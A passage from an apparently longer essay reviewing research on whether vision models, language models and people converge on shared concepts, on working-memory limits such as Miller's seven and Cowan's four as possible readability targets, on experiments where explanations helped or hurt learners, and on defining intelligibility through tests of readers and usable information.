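Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translation assumes two agents who already have suitable models of the world. Only experiments can show whether real learners end up with the same concepts. Researchers have compared machines with people and with other machines. The comparisons between machines matter because a model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text have little training in common. If they still form the same concepts, the world they both learned about is probably part of the reason.

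### Do machines agree with one another?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two inputs are close together in the network if their lists are similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one arrangement of things, which reflects the statistics of the world.

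Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model placed closest, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. The score is the average share of matches, from 0 to 1. More capable language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected from two unrelated models with 1,024 pairs, but it means the models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. The researchers left open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

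They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly. They suggest this is because few representations work for many tasks. A network can tell cats from dogs using many different representations, but fewer of those also let it recognise breeds and judge distances.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Some measures rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score (1,200 pairs for networks with 30 and 40 layers).

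To correct for this, they shuffled which captions went with which pictures and repeated the whole procedure many times. They then counted only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between one common measure of overall geometry and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. So better models are more alike in which things they place close together, but most of the evidence that their whole arrangements become more alike disappeared.

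Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the set. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used sets of up to 15 million, and the score for agreement on the closest ten items fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but agreement between two vision models or between two language models fell much less. Agreement between vision and language models on the closest 1% of items was stable at every size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories and arrange the details differently.

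Short captions explain only part of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues gave the language models captions of up to 500 words, and agreement with vision models stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, agreement reached only 51–58% of the level at which vision models agree with one another. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with more agreement with vision models, though the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

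*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates which items a model treats as related from how far apart it places them. Earlier measures mixed the two. For each model, the paper finds the shortest network of links that joins all the items, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap rose with the models' capability, as the neighbour score did, so more capable models also agree more about how the whole set of items is connected.

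They then gave a shared neighbour or link full credit only if its length was also the same in both models. If the lengths are d1 and d2, the credit is exp(−|ln(d1/d2)|/τ), so a smaller τ gives less credit for the same mismatch.

| τ | Credit if one length is 10% greater | Neighbour score that remains | Link score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
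| 0.01 | Less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall, since the last setting gives almost no credit for a 10% mismatch. The more telling result is that the advantage of the more capable models shrank as the requirement became stricter. You et al. used the same 1,024 pairs as the earlier studies, so their results leave Koepke et al.'s point about detail unanswered.

### Do machines agree with people?

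None of these comparisons includes a person. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 language models with ratings that psychologists collected from people in the 1970s. People rated how typical 1,049 items were of their categories, which included furniture, birds and 32 others. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, for example.

Shani and colleagues used an algorithm to sort each model's representations of the words into as many groups as there are human categories. They scored the match between these groups and the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models reached about 0.55 on average at their best layers. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

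The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represents typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. But this tests representations, and a model might still rank the birds correctly if asked. The researchers needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't include GPT-5 or Claude.

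Shani and colleagues then asked whether people and models make the same trade-off between compression and meaning. They gave each set of categories a score that combines two measures, with lower scores being more efficient. The first is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is. This is 1 bit for eight items in two groups of four, and 3 bits for eight items in groups of one. The second is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Large groups score low on the first measure and high on the second. The models' groups always had a lower total score than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but help them to reason flexibly.

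However, this comparison favours the models. The distances come from the models' own representations, and the sorting algorithm chooses groups that make those distances small. Human categories would probably look inefficient by this standard even if they were the best possible compression of the similarities people perceive.

Studies that ask models to compare objects report closer agreement. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects how alike the other two seem. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), the human data consist of 4.7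 million judgements about 1,854 objects by 12,340 people.

Researchers can use such choices to estimate a set of dimensions, such as "animal-related", and to give each object a value on each dimension so that the values predict the choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues did this for people and for two models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, obtaining 66 dimensions for each. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, and the models' arrangements of the objects closely matched the human one.

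Machines' concepts only partly match people's. People often disagree about which of three items is the odd one out, so even a perfect model of the average person could predict only about 68% of individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from language models fall short of this ceiling and seem to differ from people's on visual dimensions. A model's apparent concepts may also depend on the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), the structure behind GPT-3's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in the human structure from the same task, but less than half of the variance in a structure based on features that a language model had verified. People's concepts were much the same across tasks.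 GPT-3 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

### Did the models learn their concepts from us?

A language model that groups robins with sparrows was trained on many sentences by people who do the same. Photographs also reflect human choices, since people decide what to photograph and from where. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists human dimensions that include "valuable or precious" and "feminine (stereotypical)". A learner that knew nothing about people would have no reason to sort objects in these ways, so a model that does so almost certainly learned it from people.

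Colour shows how hard it is to rule out that people and machines agree because the machines' data reflect human senses. Huh and colleagues derived roughly the same arrangement of colours from human perception, from the colours that occur together in photographs and from the words that occur together in text. These sources are not independent, because cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in human eyes, and the people who write about colours see them with those eyes. A species with four kinds of receptor might build cameras that lead to a different arrangement.

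Because models learn from shared human sources, they should agree with people, and with one another, more than independent learners would. Their agreement on broad categories may therefore overstate how much agreement the world alone would produce. The disagreement about details is harder to attribute to human data, though pictures and text carry different information.

Better evidence would come from a system that learned from sensors or its own actions, without human text, labels or choice of pictures. We could test whether its representations group the 1,854 objects roughly as people do. If they did, the likely cause would be the world or some limit that all learners share. World models, which learn to predict how a situation changes after an action, are candidates. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis to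 these models as largely unexplored. But world models usually learn in environments that people designed. Similarly, grandmasters have learned some concepts from a chess program that trained only against itself, but the program was learning a game that people invented.

Animals also learn without human text. Hampton mentions in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024) that some pigeons can, after long training, detect cancerous tissue in X-rays about as well as pathologists. This fits the idea that a good learner can pick up a concept when it needs to. But the trainers chose the category and taught it to the birds, so the result doesn't show that pigeons would have arrived at it on their own.

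### Concepts and the scale of the observer

Even data that no person had selected would come from instruments that work at a particular scale. Temperature is a good summary of a gas for an observer much larger than a molecule and much slower than molecular collisions, but an observer who could follow single molecules would lose information by using it. Similarly, treating water as a continuous fluid works for pipes but fails for a handful of molecules. If no single description works at every scale, learners will share concepts only if they observe the world at similar scales and for similar purposes. Current models would then be converging on concepts suited to the scales at which people record the world.

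Wentworth could reply, as with the gear, that noise soon destroys such details. This reply seems right for an observer who wants to predict the gas a moment later, but less so for one who cares about the next collision.

The argument weakens the claim that every mind must share our concepts more than it weakens a definition of intelligibility for people, which doesn't need concepts that would suit a bacterium. We could specify that the readers observe the world at human scale, which depends on their bodies and instruments, not on how they think. The definition would then refer to a particular audience but still not to human psychology.

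### Natural or only economical?

Philosophers disagree about whether a concept is natural because it matches a division in the world or because it suits the mind that uses it. Peter Gärdenfors has developed the second view in most detail. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that he represents objects as points in a space where similar objects are close together. Colours, for example, have positions in hue, saturation and brightness, and researchers can calculate these positions from people's judgements of similarity.

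For Gärdenfors, a natural concept must be a convex region of such a space, so anything between two members is also a member. Green qualifies, because any shade between two greens is green. Nelson Goodman's invented property "grue" applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue, so its region is split at that date and isn't convex. Gärdenfors and Igor Douven later added that good concepts balance informativeness against economy, since creatures with limited minds need both.

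Scholz and Vosgerau object that these criteria pick out "cognitive sparseness", or economy of thought, rather than naturalness. They argue that the theory can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones because it doesn't tie concepts firmly enough to the real world. For example, "unicorn" might occupy as tidy a region as "horse". They propose that natural concepts are the ones revealed through interaction with the real world. David Lewis had already rejected the idea that facts about human psychology could make some properties more natural than others.

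For intelligibility, however, a concept's economy may matter more than whether it refers to something real. Readers understand stories about unicorns, and the chemists who used the concept of phlogiston understood it, though neither thing exists. The DNA that trees of one species share is real, yet too long to think with. But economy depends on who is thinking, and Gärdenfors's colour space already incorporates facts about human perception.

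Shani and colleagues found that human categories weren't the best compromise between compression and meaning. This is weak evidence that we can't derive our concepts from that general principle without data about people. It is weak because they measured distances in the models' representations.

### From birds and furniture to proofs

Nearly all of this evidence is about everyday words or things that can be photographed. Hampton sorts concepts by whether physical and social reality, the conventions of a language community or a person's own experience makes them right or wrong. Technical concepts belong to the first kind, and people mostly learn them through explicit teaching. Whales and bats are both mammals, though they look very different. Children have to restructure their ideas about physics before they can understand it properly, and scientists also struggled to distinguish heat from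 temperature. Some technical concepts also depend on decisions, as when astronomers voted in 2006 for a new definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

A mathematician and a language model may share the concept of a prime number because both learned it from the same textbooks. The experiments do not show whether people would find a new concept natural if a machine had introduced it to complete a proof. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do many tasks well, and say that special-purpose systems may find shortcuts of their own. A program that only searches for proofs might be one of these special-purpose systems.

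Peculiarities of human learning also affect which unfamiliar concepts people learn easily. Hampton describes experiments in which people easily learned to sort dot patterns by their similarity to a central example, even one they had never seen. People typically find it hard to discover a rule such as "has at least two of these three features", which a program could find by checking a short list of possibilities. If a proof relied on such a concept, people might struggle with the concept even if it was precise, useful and easy to state.

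For everyday objects, the evidence supports a modest version of the shared-concepts approach. An author can expect most readers, human or machine, to sort familiar things into roughly the same broad categories, but not to agree on which members of a category are typical or how similar they are. It is still unclear how much of the agreement on categories comes from the world and how much from human data. For technical results, the approach has almost no independent support, so an author would still need to know what the readers have studied.

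## How few facts about people would a readability target need?

A full list of what readers have studied could be very long. Describing readers by a few numbers, such as how many things a person can keep in mind at once, would be more convenient. An author, or a program that writes explanations, could use these numbers as a readability target and rearrange a result until it met the target. Intelligibility would still depend on an audience, but the reader model would be very small.

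### How much can people hold in mind?

The best-known number is seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people repeated a list they had just heard, and found that they could usually manage about seven items. Working memory seems to be limited by the number of items and hardly at all by how much information each one contains. In one experiment, people remembered about five words, each chosen from 1,000 and so carrying about 10 bits, but only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. If memory held a fixed amount of information, as Miller had first supposed, people who could remember seven decimal digits, or about 23 bits, should have remembered only two or three words. Miller called the items chunks, meaning groups of smaller items that a person has learned to treat as one.

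Larger chunks let people remember more. The sequence 101000100111001110 has 18 binary digits, twice as many as most people can repeat. Someone who has learned a digit from 0 to 7 for each possible group of three has to remember only 504716. Miller describes how Sidney Smith practised such codes on himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Other people, who studied a code for only five or ten minutes, improved less than Miller and Smith had expected. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose part of the next group while translating the last one.

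Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is about four chunks, and usually between three and five. In ordinary memory tests people rehearse the list or join items into chunks that the experimenter doesn't know about, so counting the items they recall overstates the number of chunks. Cowan therefore relied on four kinds of evidence:

- Experimenters present so much at once that people have no time to group it.
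- They stop people from rehearsing or regrouping, for example by making them repeat one word over and over.
- They look for a sudden drop in speed or accuracy as the number of items grows, which tends to come after about four.
- They look for indirect signs, such as people's habit of recalling long lists in clusters of about four.

Cowan also excluded tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can then empty their memory and fill it again. A mathematician with a proof on her desk can do the same. So the limit of four may be how much she can think about at one moment, but we can't work out from it how long or complicated a proof she can follow.

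The number of items people can hold in short-term memory also varies more than a simple target would suggest. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, a review, gives spans of about eight digits, six words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives three to five meaningful items for young adults and notes that people differ. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, the model that best fitted one large set of results needed two parameters besides capacity, one for chunks that break into their components and one for chunks that people keep in long-term memory.

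In *Dispelling the magic*, a commentary on Cowan, Niels Taatgen argues that a theory of memory should explain the limited capacity, not use it to explain other things. This objection matters less for a readability target than for a science of memory. A cook can rely on the boiling point of water without knowing what causes it. But a cook who moves to the mountains needs to know that the boiling point depends on air pressure, and an author who writes for a new audience may need to know what the limit of four depends on.

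Graeme Halford and colleagues measured how many variables people can relate to one another by asking them to interpret graphs of statistical interactions (*How many variables can humans process?*, 2005). Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as when fertiliser helps only plants that get enough water. In a three-way interaction, how much the fertiliser's effect depends on water might also differ between clay and sand. People have to consider all the factors together, so they can't easily divide the problem into smaller ones. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way ones. They were apparently academics who were used to such data, according to a passage quoted on a blog, *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). The University of Queensland (2005)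 added that confidence fell too, and warned that an overloaded worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision.

These results suggest a target in which no step of an argument requires the reader to hold more than four chunks in mind or relate more than four variables. But an author can meet that target by cutting the argument into smaller steps and naming the intermediate results. Formal proofs consist of very small steps, but Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines. A useful target would therefore also have to limit the number of steps and new names.

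### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, was interested in the same trade-off. A computer could play a chess endgame perfectly by using a table with the best move for every position, which is quick to consult but far too long to memorise. It could also use a short program that searches all possible continuations. A person could memorise the program but couldn't carry out the search. Michie used the term "human window" for the region in between, where knowledge is compact enough to remember and quick enough to apply in one's head.

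Donald Michie also proposed a demanding standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which a system meets if people do measurably better at a task after studying what it has learned. One early system for learning chess endgame strategies took a shortcut. It allowed roughly seven clauses in each definition, plus or minus two, based on Miller's estimate of how many items people can repeat from memory. The number of rules people can follow may well be different, and Miller himself suspected that the many sevens in psychology were a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

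Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, replaced the borrowed number with a "cognitive window" that has two bounds. Their program learned rules for the first player in noughts and crosses. One rule is that you can win in two moves if you have a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

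One bound concerns how hard the rules are to learn. Ai and colleagues assume that a person learns by searching through possible sets of rules. Suppose that there are m possible shapes of rule, that each has at most j conditions, and that there are p concepts to put in them. Each rule then has up to 1 + j places to fill, with p choices for each, so there are at most m × p^(1+j) different rules. For n rules the size of the search space is

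B = m^n × p^((1+j)n).

Here n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can understand, so the bound B varies between groups. Ai and colleagues put n at 4 for a group of university students. With four shapes, two concepts and at most two conditions, B is 4⁴ × 2¹², or about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, for which the same formula gives 4⁷ × 2²¹, or about 34 billion. They conjecture that an explanation does harm if its search space exceeds the bound.

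The other bound concerns how hard the rules are to apply. Ai and colleagues add up the cost of everything a person would have to process. A variable costs 1, a constant costs as much as it has characters, and a statement costs 1 plus the cost of everything in it. They write a board as a statement about its nine squares, with e for an empty square, so every board costs 10. Take the position whose rows are x x o, e x e and o e o. Finding a legal move for x costs 34:

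| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: which position, S, can follow this one? | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer: x moves to the middle of the bottom row | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| The result "true" | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

They then compare the effort of applying the learned rules with the effort of solving the problem from the minimum information, here the legal moves and what counts as a win. They predict that an explanation won't help if the rules don't save any effort. The concept of a pair saves effort because it lets the player judge a position without working through every reply.

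### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues first tested their explanations on noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game, and the German school pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take territories on three islands and win by controlling a whole island or three sources of the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people are likely to notice.

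The main experiment had two groups of 29 people, all recruited online and with middling scores at the start. Both groups answered 15 questions, studied nine positions with the right answers and then answered 15 more. One group also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had produced from the program's rules.

| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No clear difference |
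| Win in two moves | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

This fits the cognitive window. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, the rule for two moves is both small and useful, and the rules for three moves exceed the bound. None of the people asked to describe the three-move strategy in writing described it well, whether or not they had been given explanations. Ai and colleagues suggest that people did worse because they had learned only part of the strategy.

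The evidence for the bound is weaker than the fit suggests. Ai and colleagues estimated n from how much of the strategy participants could describe in writing, which gave about two rules for the online group and four for the students. They then used these values to explain the results of the same experiments. A stronger test would measure n with one task and use it to predict performance on another. The study also had only 13 students, too few to show whether explanations helped them, and the researchers call their results preliminary and the domain narrow.

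The harmful explanations correctly described a winning strategy. If this result holds more widely, a true and complete explanation may be worse than none. Even a crude target might therefore be worth having, since an author could use it to decide when to leave something out.

### One number for each reader

Porcedda (2023), in *Interpretability Is Not Explainability*, tries to keep the user in the definition while asking for as little information about them as possible. His formula needs one number from the user, the complexity that they can tolerate, ω_b. If an explanation has complexity ω, then its understandability is

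U = exp(−(ω / 3ω_b)²).

U is 1 for the simplest explanation, about 0.9 for one whose complexity equals the user's tolerance, and close to 0 for very complex ones. For a rule with L conditions on k different features, Porcedda sets ω = (L / k) × (L − 1).

His example is a rule that identifies a species of iris by giving a range for each of four measurements, such as a sepal length between 5.0 and 5.1. The rule has four conditions on four features, so ω = (4 / 4) × 3 = 3. U is 0.89 for a user with a tolerance of 3 and 0.37 for a user with a tolerance of 1.

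Porcedda doesn't estimate anyone's tolerance, and he chose the curve for its shape instead of fitting it to data. The formula also depends on what counts as one condition. "Between 5.0 and 5.1" could be two conditions, "at least 5.0" and "at most 5.1". Counted that way, the rule has eight conditions on four features and a complexity of (8 / 4) × 7 = 14, and U for the user with a tolerance of 3 falls from 0.89 to 0.09. Most people probably read a range as one condition, but that is a fact about how they group information, and it can't be derived from the formula.

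### Length, new concepts and repetition

Before setting numerical limits, it would help to know which kinds of complexity slow people down. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments on this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants saw short lists of rules that supposedly described a machine's recommendations, such as "if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, choose dairy or vegetables". They had to work out what the machine would recommend, check a recommendation, or decide whether a change in the situation would alter the answer. Three experiments were about food for aliens and three were about medicines for them.

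Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often terms were repeated. Some versions defined each new concept on its own line and then used its name, while others left the concept unnamed inside longer rules. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
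| Naming and defining the concepts separately | +7.9 | +13.0 |
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more repetition of a term | +0.9 | +1.9 |

A new concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to make the rules faster to use by shortening them, but participants were slower. The researchers suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

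This is awkward for a target based on chunks, because naming an intermediate result is the obvious way to keep each step small. But a name that appears only twice in a short puzzle is unlikely to be worth learning, unlike a lemma that a mathematician uses for years.

None of the variations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people may have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. The analysis also excluded most of the 900 people who signed up, mainly because they had failed the practice questions, leaving 367. The experiments therefore show what makes rules slow to use for people who can use them, but not at what point people stop understanding them.

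A more recent experiment shows how badly a test of explanations can fail to measure understanding. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) propose the Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE) model. It divides understanding into perceiving, comprehending and interpreting an explanation, which it matches to the explanation's legibility, readability and interpretability respectively. For example, they suggest that a decision tree with at most five layers is readable and one with more than twenty nested branches is not.

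In March 2025 Labarta and colleagues tested part of the model on 455 people, who looked at heatmaps of the image regions that had influenced a machine's classification and judged whether the classification was correct. The researchers varied the colours to change legibility. Participants with visual impairments reported less confidence and more effort than the others, and a colour scheme designed for accessibility widened the gap. But the colours made no difference to accuracy, which averaged 51.4%, barely better than guessing. Average confidence was 73%.

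Labarta and colleagues think the results support CUE, because legibility affected how hard people found the task. But if almost nobody could do the task, the results can't show whether CUE predicts who will understand an explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy also supports Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding.

CUE has no formula for the reader, but it includes the reader's "visualization knowledge" and "domain knowledge". Lage and colleagues tried to keep such knowledge out by choosing aliens, so that nobody would have relevant experience, and supplying a dictionary with every term. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of length, but readers of a real result always have some prior knowledge.

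### What counts as one item?

The telephone number 01123581321 is easy to remember only for someone who recognises the Fibonacci sequence, so we can't predict who will remember it from a memory capacity of four chunks alone. We also need to know who has learned the sequence.

Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another in long-term memory and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. His example is the twelve-letter string "fbicbsibmirs", in which an American may see four familiar abbreviations: FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Someone who has never heard of these organisations has to remember the letters. The American may even have fewer than four chunks, because the FBI and the IRS are both government agencies and CBS and IBM are both companies, and these links could help with recall.

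Cowan could measure a stable limit because he chose experiments that prevented people from using most of what they knew. A readability target has to work when readers use everything they know. Four chunks might cover a page for a specialist but only half a line for a beginner. The limit on variables may also vary with what readers know, since someone who has the concept of density can often replace mass and volume with one quantity.

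Some authors treat transparency or small size as enough to make a model intelligible. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that this presupposes an observer with the right background. A small decision tree is easy to follow for someone who knows how decision trees work, but other people tend to assume that the top feature is the most important, which isn't necessarily true. Sokol and Vogt also note that people build new chunks through repeated exposure, so a tree can become easier to read without changing size.

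### How long would a mathematician's list be?

A target for mathematicians would need to specify their capacity and list what they can treat as one item. Nobody seems to have counted the entries. As a rough estimate, a mathematician who learned five definitions, theorems or techniques a day on 250 days a year would have 12,500 after ten years. The true number could be several times larger or smaller, but the estimate isn't unreasonably high, since Miller thought that an ordinary person can identify several thousand words and several thousand objects.

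The list would also have to record which entries bring others to mind, because Cowan defines chunks by associations. The 12,500 entries form about 78 million pairs. Most would have no association worth recording, but somebody would have to find the ones that do.

One could try to avoid the full list by checking only the concepts that a particular result uses. The proof that √2 is irrational requires little beyond squares and prime factorisation, so a teacher can quickly find out whether her students are ready for it. This works for the concepts a reader must have, but not for everything that would make the result easier. Knowing the Fibonacci sequence makes it easier to remember a telephone number that follows it, but isn't needed to read the number. Similarly, a number theorist may recognise a familiar trick in an argument even if it isn't named, and so understand at once what another reader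 has to follow line by line.

It would be simpler to describe readers by their education. "Has taken a first course in algebraic number theory" is short, but it stands for a long list of things a reader knows, which university teachers have already compiled. Textbook authors do this when they state prerequisites. But people who have taken the same course don't all remember the same things, and what they understand may depend on the order in which they learned them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught beginners both to merge two ordered sets of objects and to sort an unordered set. Those who learned merging first did better than those who learned sorting first.

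Another option is to assume, as Lage and colleagues did, that readers know nothing the text doesn't define. The list is then empty, but the text becomes enormous. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that defined everything would include much of a mathematical education, and specialists such as Dunn and Radziwiłł would find it harder to read than the version they have.

Whether the reader model is still thin depends on what it was supposed to leave out. A capacity of four plus 12,500 entries is a lot of data, but most of it records what people have learned, not how they think. The model could still fit the narrow version of the no-psychology claim, if we allow the capacity as a single measured number. Fluency is harder to fit. The people who had studied Smith's codes for ten minutes knew them, but couldn't use them fast enough to get the full benefit. The list would need a score for how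 readily each reader can use each entry, and these scores would change with practice, even while someone was reading the result. An author could measure the scores without explaining them, but only by testing the readers.

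## Can a test on readers replace a theory of how they think?

If an author has to test readers anyway, we could define intelligibility by the test. A result would be intelligible to a group of readers if studying it enabled them to do certain things they couldn't do before. This definition refers to readers but contains no theory of how they think. Similarly, we can find out whether a key opens a lock by trying it, without knowing how the lock works.

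De Regt's CIT1 is partly a test on readers, and Delarivière and colleagues also look for abilities in a reader. A definition of intelligibility based on such tests needs a fuller account of which abilities to test.

### What should readers be able to do?

The logician Jeremy Avigad took this approach to proofs in his 2008 essay *Understanding Proofs*. He argued that when we say someone understands a proof, we are mostly talking about what she can do. For example, she may be able to:

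- answer challenges to the proof and fill in missing steps;
- give an overview of the argument;
- separate the key ideas from the routine steps;
- point out where the proof uses each assumption of the theorem;
- adapt the argument to prove something related.

Gómez-Serrano's complaint that readers of the Navier–Stokes paper can't tell its important parts from the routine ones fits this list closely. A patient reader might still be able to check the paper's individual steps. So a proof can give readers some of these abilities but not others, and calling it intelligible means little until we choose which ones count.

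Avigad also looked at computer programs that fill in the routine steps of proofs, because a programmer has to describe that ability precisely. An examiner only has to find out whether a reader can fill in a step, not how the reader does it.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron, De Regt and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to science in general. They propose to measure any agent's understanding by what it can do, whether the agent is a person, a machine learning model or a person working with such a model. Some of their questions ask for information, some for an explanation, and some for how things would differ under other circumstances. The student who said that the planet is warming "because of the greenhouse effect" would do well on the first kind but perhaps not on the others.

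De Regt's kind of understanding doesn't depend on subjective awareness. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, this is part of why he and his colleagues began to work on whether there could be a common benchmark for people and machines. He was still exploring such a measure in November 2025, as Middlebrooks reported in *Does AI understand what it produces?*

Like Kelp, Barman and colleagues grade people's understanding rather than the results they study, but a test makes it easy to use readers' scores to grade a result too. We can test the same readers before and after they study the result, or give half of them a different text, and attribute the difference in scores to what they read.

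One proposal in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) is that an android has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert, which is also how we recognise understanding in our colleagues. Even if this doesn't settle whether the android understands, it is a good test of the android's explanations.

A group of readers could take the test instead of one person. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) defines understanding partly as the ability to explain claims, with their assumptions, methods and limitations, and to challenge claims and reject them when necessary. It adds that no single individual holds scientific understanding. Three specialists who had each mastered a third of a long proof might together answer every question about it, though each would fail alone. A definition based on tests has to specify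 whether that counts as passing, but it can do so either way.

A harder problem is that a test score shows an ability only if the reader couldn't have got the score without it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a set of questions about arguments by relying on accidental patterns in the questions, which people typically don't notice. A benchmark that suits people may therefore not suit machines. Barman and colleagues could reply that questions about changed circumstances are harder to answer without the ability being tested, but someone would have to check this for each kind of reader.

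When a student answers ten exam questions correctly, the teacher infers that the student could answer a hundred others like them. With people this is usually safe, because most find it easier to learn a method than to memorise a hundred answers. So even a good exam relies on an assumption about how people think, although nobody needs to write it down.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a mathematical version of the idea. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information describes how much one quantity reveals about another to someone with unlimited computing power. By this measure, an encrypted message may completely reveal an enemy's plans, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt it, even though most people who intercept it will learn nothing from it.

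Xu and colleagues therefore specify which ways of predicting are open to the reader. They call this set a predictive family, V. Each member f of V takes a text x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains after reading is

H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

where E is the average over texts and answers, and inf is the lowest value that the members of V can reach or approach. The usable information is the amount by which reading reduces the uncertainty:

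I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader sees no text.

Suppose the enemy is equally likely to attack or retreat, so a reader who hasn't seen the message has 1 bit of uncertainty. The table shows what four readers can learn from the message.

| Reader | Probability given to the true plan | Uncertainty left (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can compute anything | 1 | 0 | 1 |
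| Has partly broken the code and is right nine times in ten | 0.9 when right, 0.1 when wrong | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Can't decrypt | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Can't decrypt, but a colleague has decrypted the message for her | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Decrypting the message adds no Shannon information, but for a reader who can't decrypt it herself, it raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. A good explanation may do something similar. Everything in it might follow from what the reader already knows, but she couldn't have worked it out.

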